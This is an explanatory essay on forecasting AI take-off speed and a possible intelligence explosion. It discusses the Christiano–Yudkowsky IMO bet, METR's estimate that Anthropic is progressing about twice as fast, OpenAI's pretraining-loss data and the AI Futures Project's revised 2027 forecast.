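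Another possibility is that better algorithms depend on growing compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but a run with 100,000 times the compute four times as efficient. If so, part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from companies enlarging their runs every year. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might find good ideas just as quickly but gain less from each. Davidson thinks this would slow progress only slightly, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and compute changes little in that time. How often companies do this is a guess, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would confirm it.

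Growth could also end because the remaining problems need slow experiments in the physical world, or because governments stop it. None of these limits has to take effect before superintelligence, so a forecaster who relies on one should estimate when it would take effect.

### What gradual and sudden views expect beforehand

Christiano expects a gradual take-off, with companies competing to sell slightly worse AI before any AI could transform the world. If he is right, revenue and AI's help with research should climb for years, and the leading developers should stay close together. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for a sudden take-off, in which AI may lack something important until late and then improve extremely quickly. In that case, the economy could look fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence.

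This makes the gradual view easier to refute. If take-off is close, an ordinary year is evidence against the gradual view, while the sudden view is compatible with almost any number of ordinary years. So far, AI revenue has grown steeply, and the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones, which is roughly what the gradual view predicts. But growth in world output hasn't visibly sped up. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 with growth still at 3%, the gradual view would have been wrong in an important way about how AI affects the economy before take-off, even if the later doublings came in Christiano's order.

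### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated take-off in late 2021 and eventually found a near-term question they disagreed on, whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the 2025 contest. Christiano's February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded his probability as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%.

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability Christiano did, so the result is modest evidence in his favour, and a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one.

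AI's gold medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is weaker evidence about take-off speed than about how fast AI learns mathematics. Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gave gold a low chance, and most of them weren't reasoning from Christiano's theory. His low probability looks like a common underestimate of AI progress in mathematics, which someone with either view of take-off could have made. Yudkowsky's probability didn't follow closely from his theory either, since AI could easily have missed gold in 2025 and still suddenly become superhuman in 2035.

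Progress toward gold also looked fairly gradual. A Google DeepMind system scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one point short of gold, though it took up to three days on some problems. The 2025 models scored 35 within the time limit, and several systems had perfect scores in 2026. The years before 2024 are harder to judge because no company had published a comparable result, so scores may have jumped to 28.

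Christiano also gave less than 4% to AI solving the hardest problem by 2025. DeepMind's 2024 system solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But Christiano had written a rule for choosing the hardest problem based on the branches of mathematics involved. Under that rule, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which the system failed to solve. Testing take-off views would have required a different question, such as whether AI would go from no medal to gold within a year. Christiano should have given that a much lower probability than Yudkowsky.

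### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By 2026, researchers could look for the feedback loop itself by estimating *research acceleration*, the factor by which AI's help speeds up progress in AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic trying to estimate it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves.

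The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in each model's score. With other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's scores before late 2025 may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, partly because of evidence they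 couldn't publish, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the extra progress. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the current extra progress, but thought that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, an overall speed-up of 1.9 implies a research acceleration of about 1.7, and an overall speed-up of 1.4 implies about 1.3. At 1.1 overall, AI's effect would be hard to notice.

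Anthropic's employees gave mixed evidence on the cause. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, the average staff estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Also, someone who prepares an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for the chips to run it.

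A simpler explanation for the break in the trend is that Anthropic may have got the full benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running notes, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and then progressed at a steady rate. If AI's help caused the break at Anthropic, it is odd that OpenAI had a similar one before AI could help much.

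METR's 80% guess is hard to reconcile with that explanation, but outsiders can't see all the evidence behind the guess. The next year should help show which explanation is right. If reasoning training explains the change, Anthropic's pace should stay near twice its old rate until the method stops producing gains. If a strengthening feedback loop explains it, the pace should rise again, perhaps to three or four times the old rate. Another year at double the old rate would be evidence against a rapidly strengthening loop, though AI could still be providing a large, steady boost.

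### OpenAI's falling loss

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it further to reason and answer questions. A lower loss means the model gave more probability to the words that came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss since GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI tested 13 models on part of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

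That doesn't mean AI was improving seven times as fast. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of the reinforcement learning that o3 received afterwards. Loss misses such gains entirely, and it may overstate others. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capabilities indices don't show the break that OpenAI's loss does. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

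The break may also reflect a delay. gw says OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Two missing years at the old rate of 0.022 a year would explain a drop of only 0.044, compared with about 0.12 over nine months at the new rate. But the old rate is too low for this comparison if OpenAI's pretraining was stuck for much of the period it covers. If the break does reflect a delay, the rate should fall back once OpenAI has caught up. Pachocki instead expects that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. OpenAI can settle much of this by continuing to publish the same measurement.

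### The November revision

These findings surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In the AI Futures Project's response, published within a week, Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up in research. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

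They stress that 1.7 is a bigger effect than it may sound, because it applies to overall progress. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less, since research also needs chips. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group used several methods to arrive at its new forecast of 2027:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
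|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the August model that reach 1.7 by November | February 2027 |

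Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, so an error in how people there measure AI's help could affect several rows, which makes the agreement less impressive. The last method also starts from a model that METR's finding had just cast doubt on. It keeps only the few simulated futures that match the finding, and those tend to be extreme in other ways. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the forecast became later, because AI's help was growing more slowly in those runs.

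Someone who had trusted the August model should also have wondered whether METR's estimate was too high. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if the true acceleration was at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it was lower. The chance that it really is at least 1.7 then rises from 4% to 20%. A reader would need more evidence, or less faith in the old model, to treat the figure as established. Mowshowitz notes some further evidence from six weeks earlier, when Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The group was right to shorten its forecasts, but how much it should have shortened them depends heavily on how reliable a single assessment is.

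### The case for a slower take-off

Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI is already better at research and is improving faster. He considers them only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence.

The findings are most informative about one of the three stages in Davidson's loop, the link from better AI to more research labour, which he now considers much stronger. They are also evidence against the view, which he attributes to some economists, that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips, because progress at Anthropic had accelerated without faster compute growth. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, when AI supplies ten or a hundred times as much labour. Davidson thinks the question "still could go either way" and is less confident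 of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

Even a slower feedback loop could bring rapid change. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI automates AI research, even if it never accelerates further. If going from automated research to superintelligence would take six years at the old pace, it would take two or three at the new one. That is slower than the take-off in the AI Futures Project's scenario, by the project's own measure, but it would still leave governments very little time.

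Three weeks after METR's assessment came out, Erdil still gave only about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If one happens by then, that would be evidence for Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to 1, and if not, for Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1. Neither result alone would settle who is right, and an explosion would come too late to be much use as a test. They disagree mainly over whether a fixed stock of chips would stall the loop of AI speeding up AI research. A better early test would be to ask both to forecast how fast a company's models will improve next year if its AI labour grows tenfold and its supply of chips only doubles.

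### What outsiders can't see

Such a test needs data that AI companies mostly keep private. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's work because it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR had the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and did so.

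The published record can also differ from the private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A forecaster who relied on the public wording could have recorded a "no" when the private evidence was close to even.

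Outside review can also catch simpler errors. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the models covered in the report was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

Secrecy affects the timing of forecasts as well as their scores. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so a break in the trend can be months old when the public first sees it. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

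AI companies are starting to publish some of the data. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outsiders still can't rerun OpenAI's test, because the test text comes from the company's private code.

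Companies could also publish old forecasts once they are no longer commercially sensitive. Anthropic showed METR, among other material, its predictions of how a future model would score. If Anthropic released those predictions with their original dates some months after the model came out, outsiders could check whether the people closest to the feedback loop had predicted its next step correctly.
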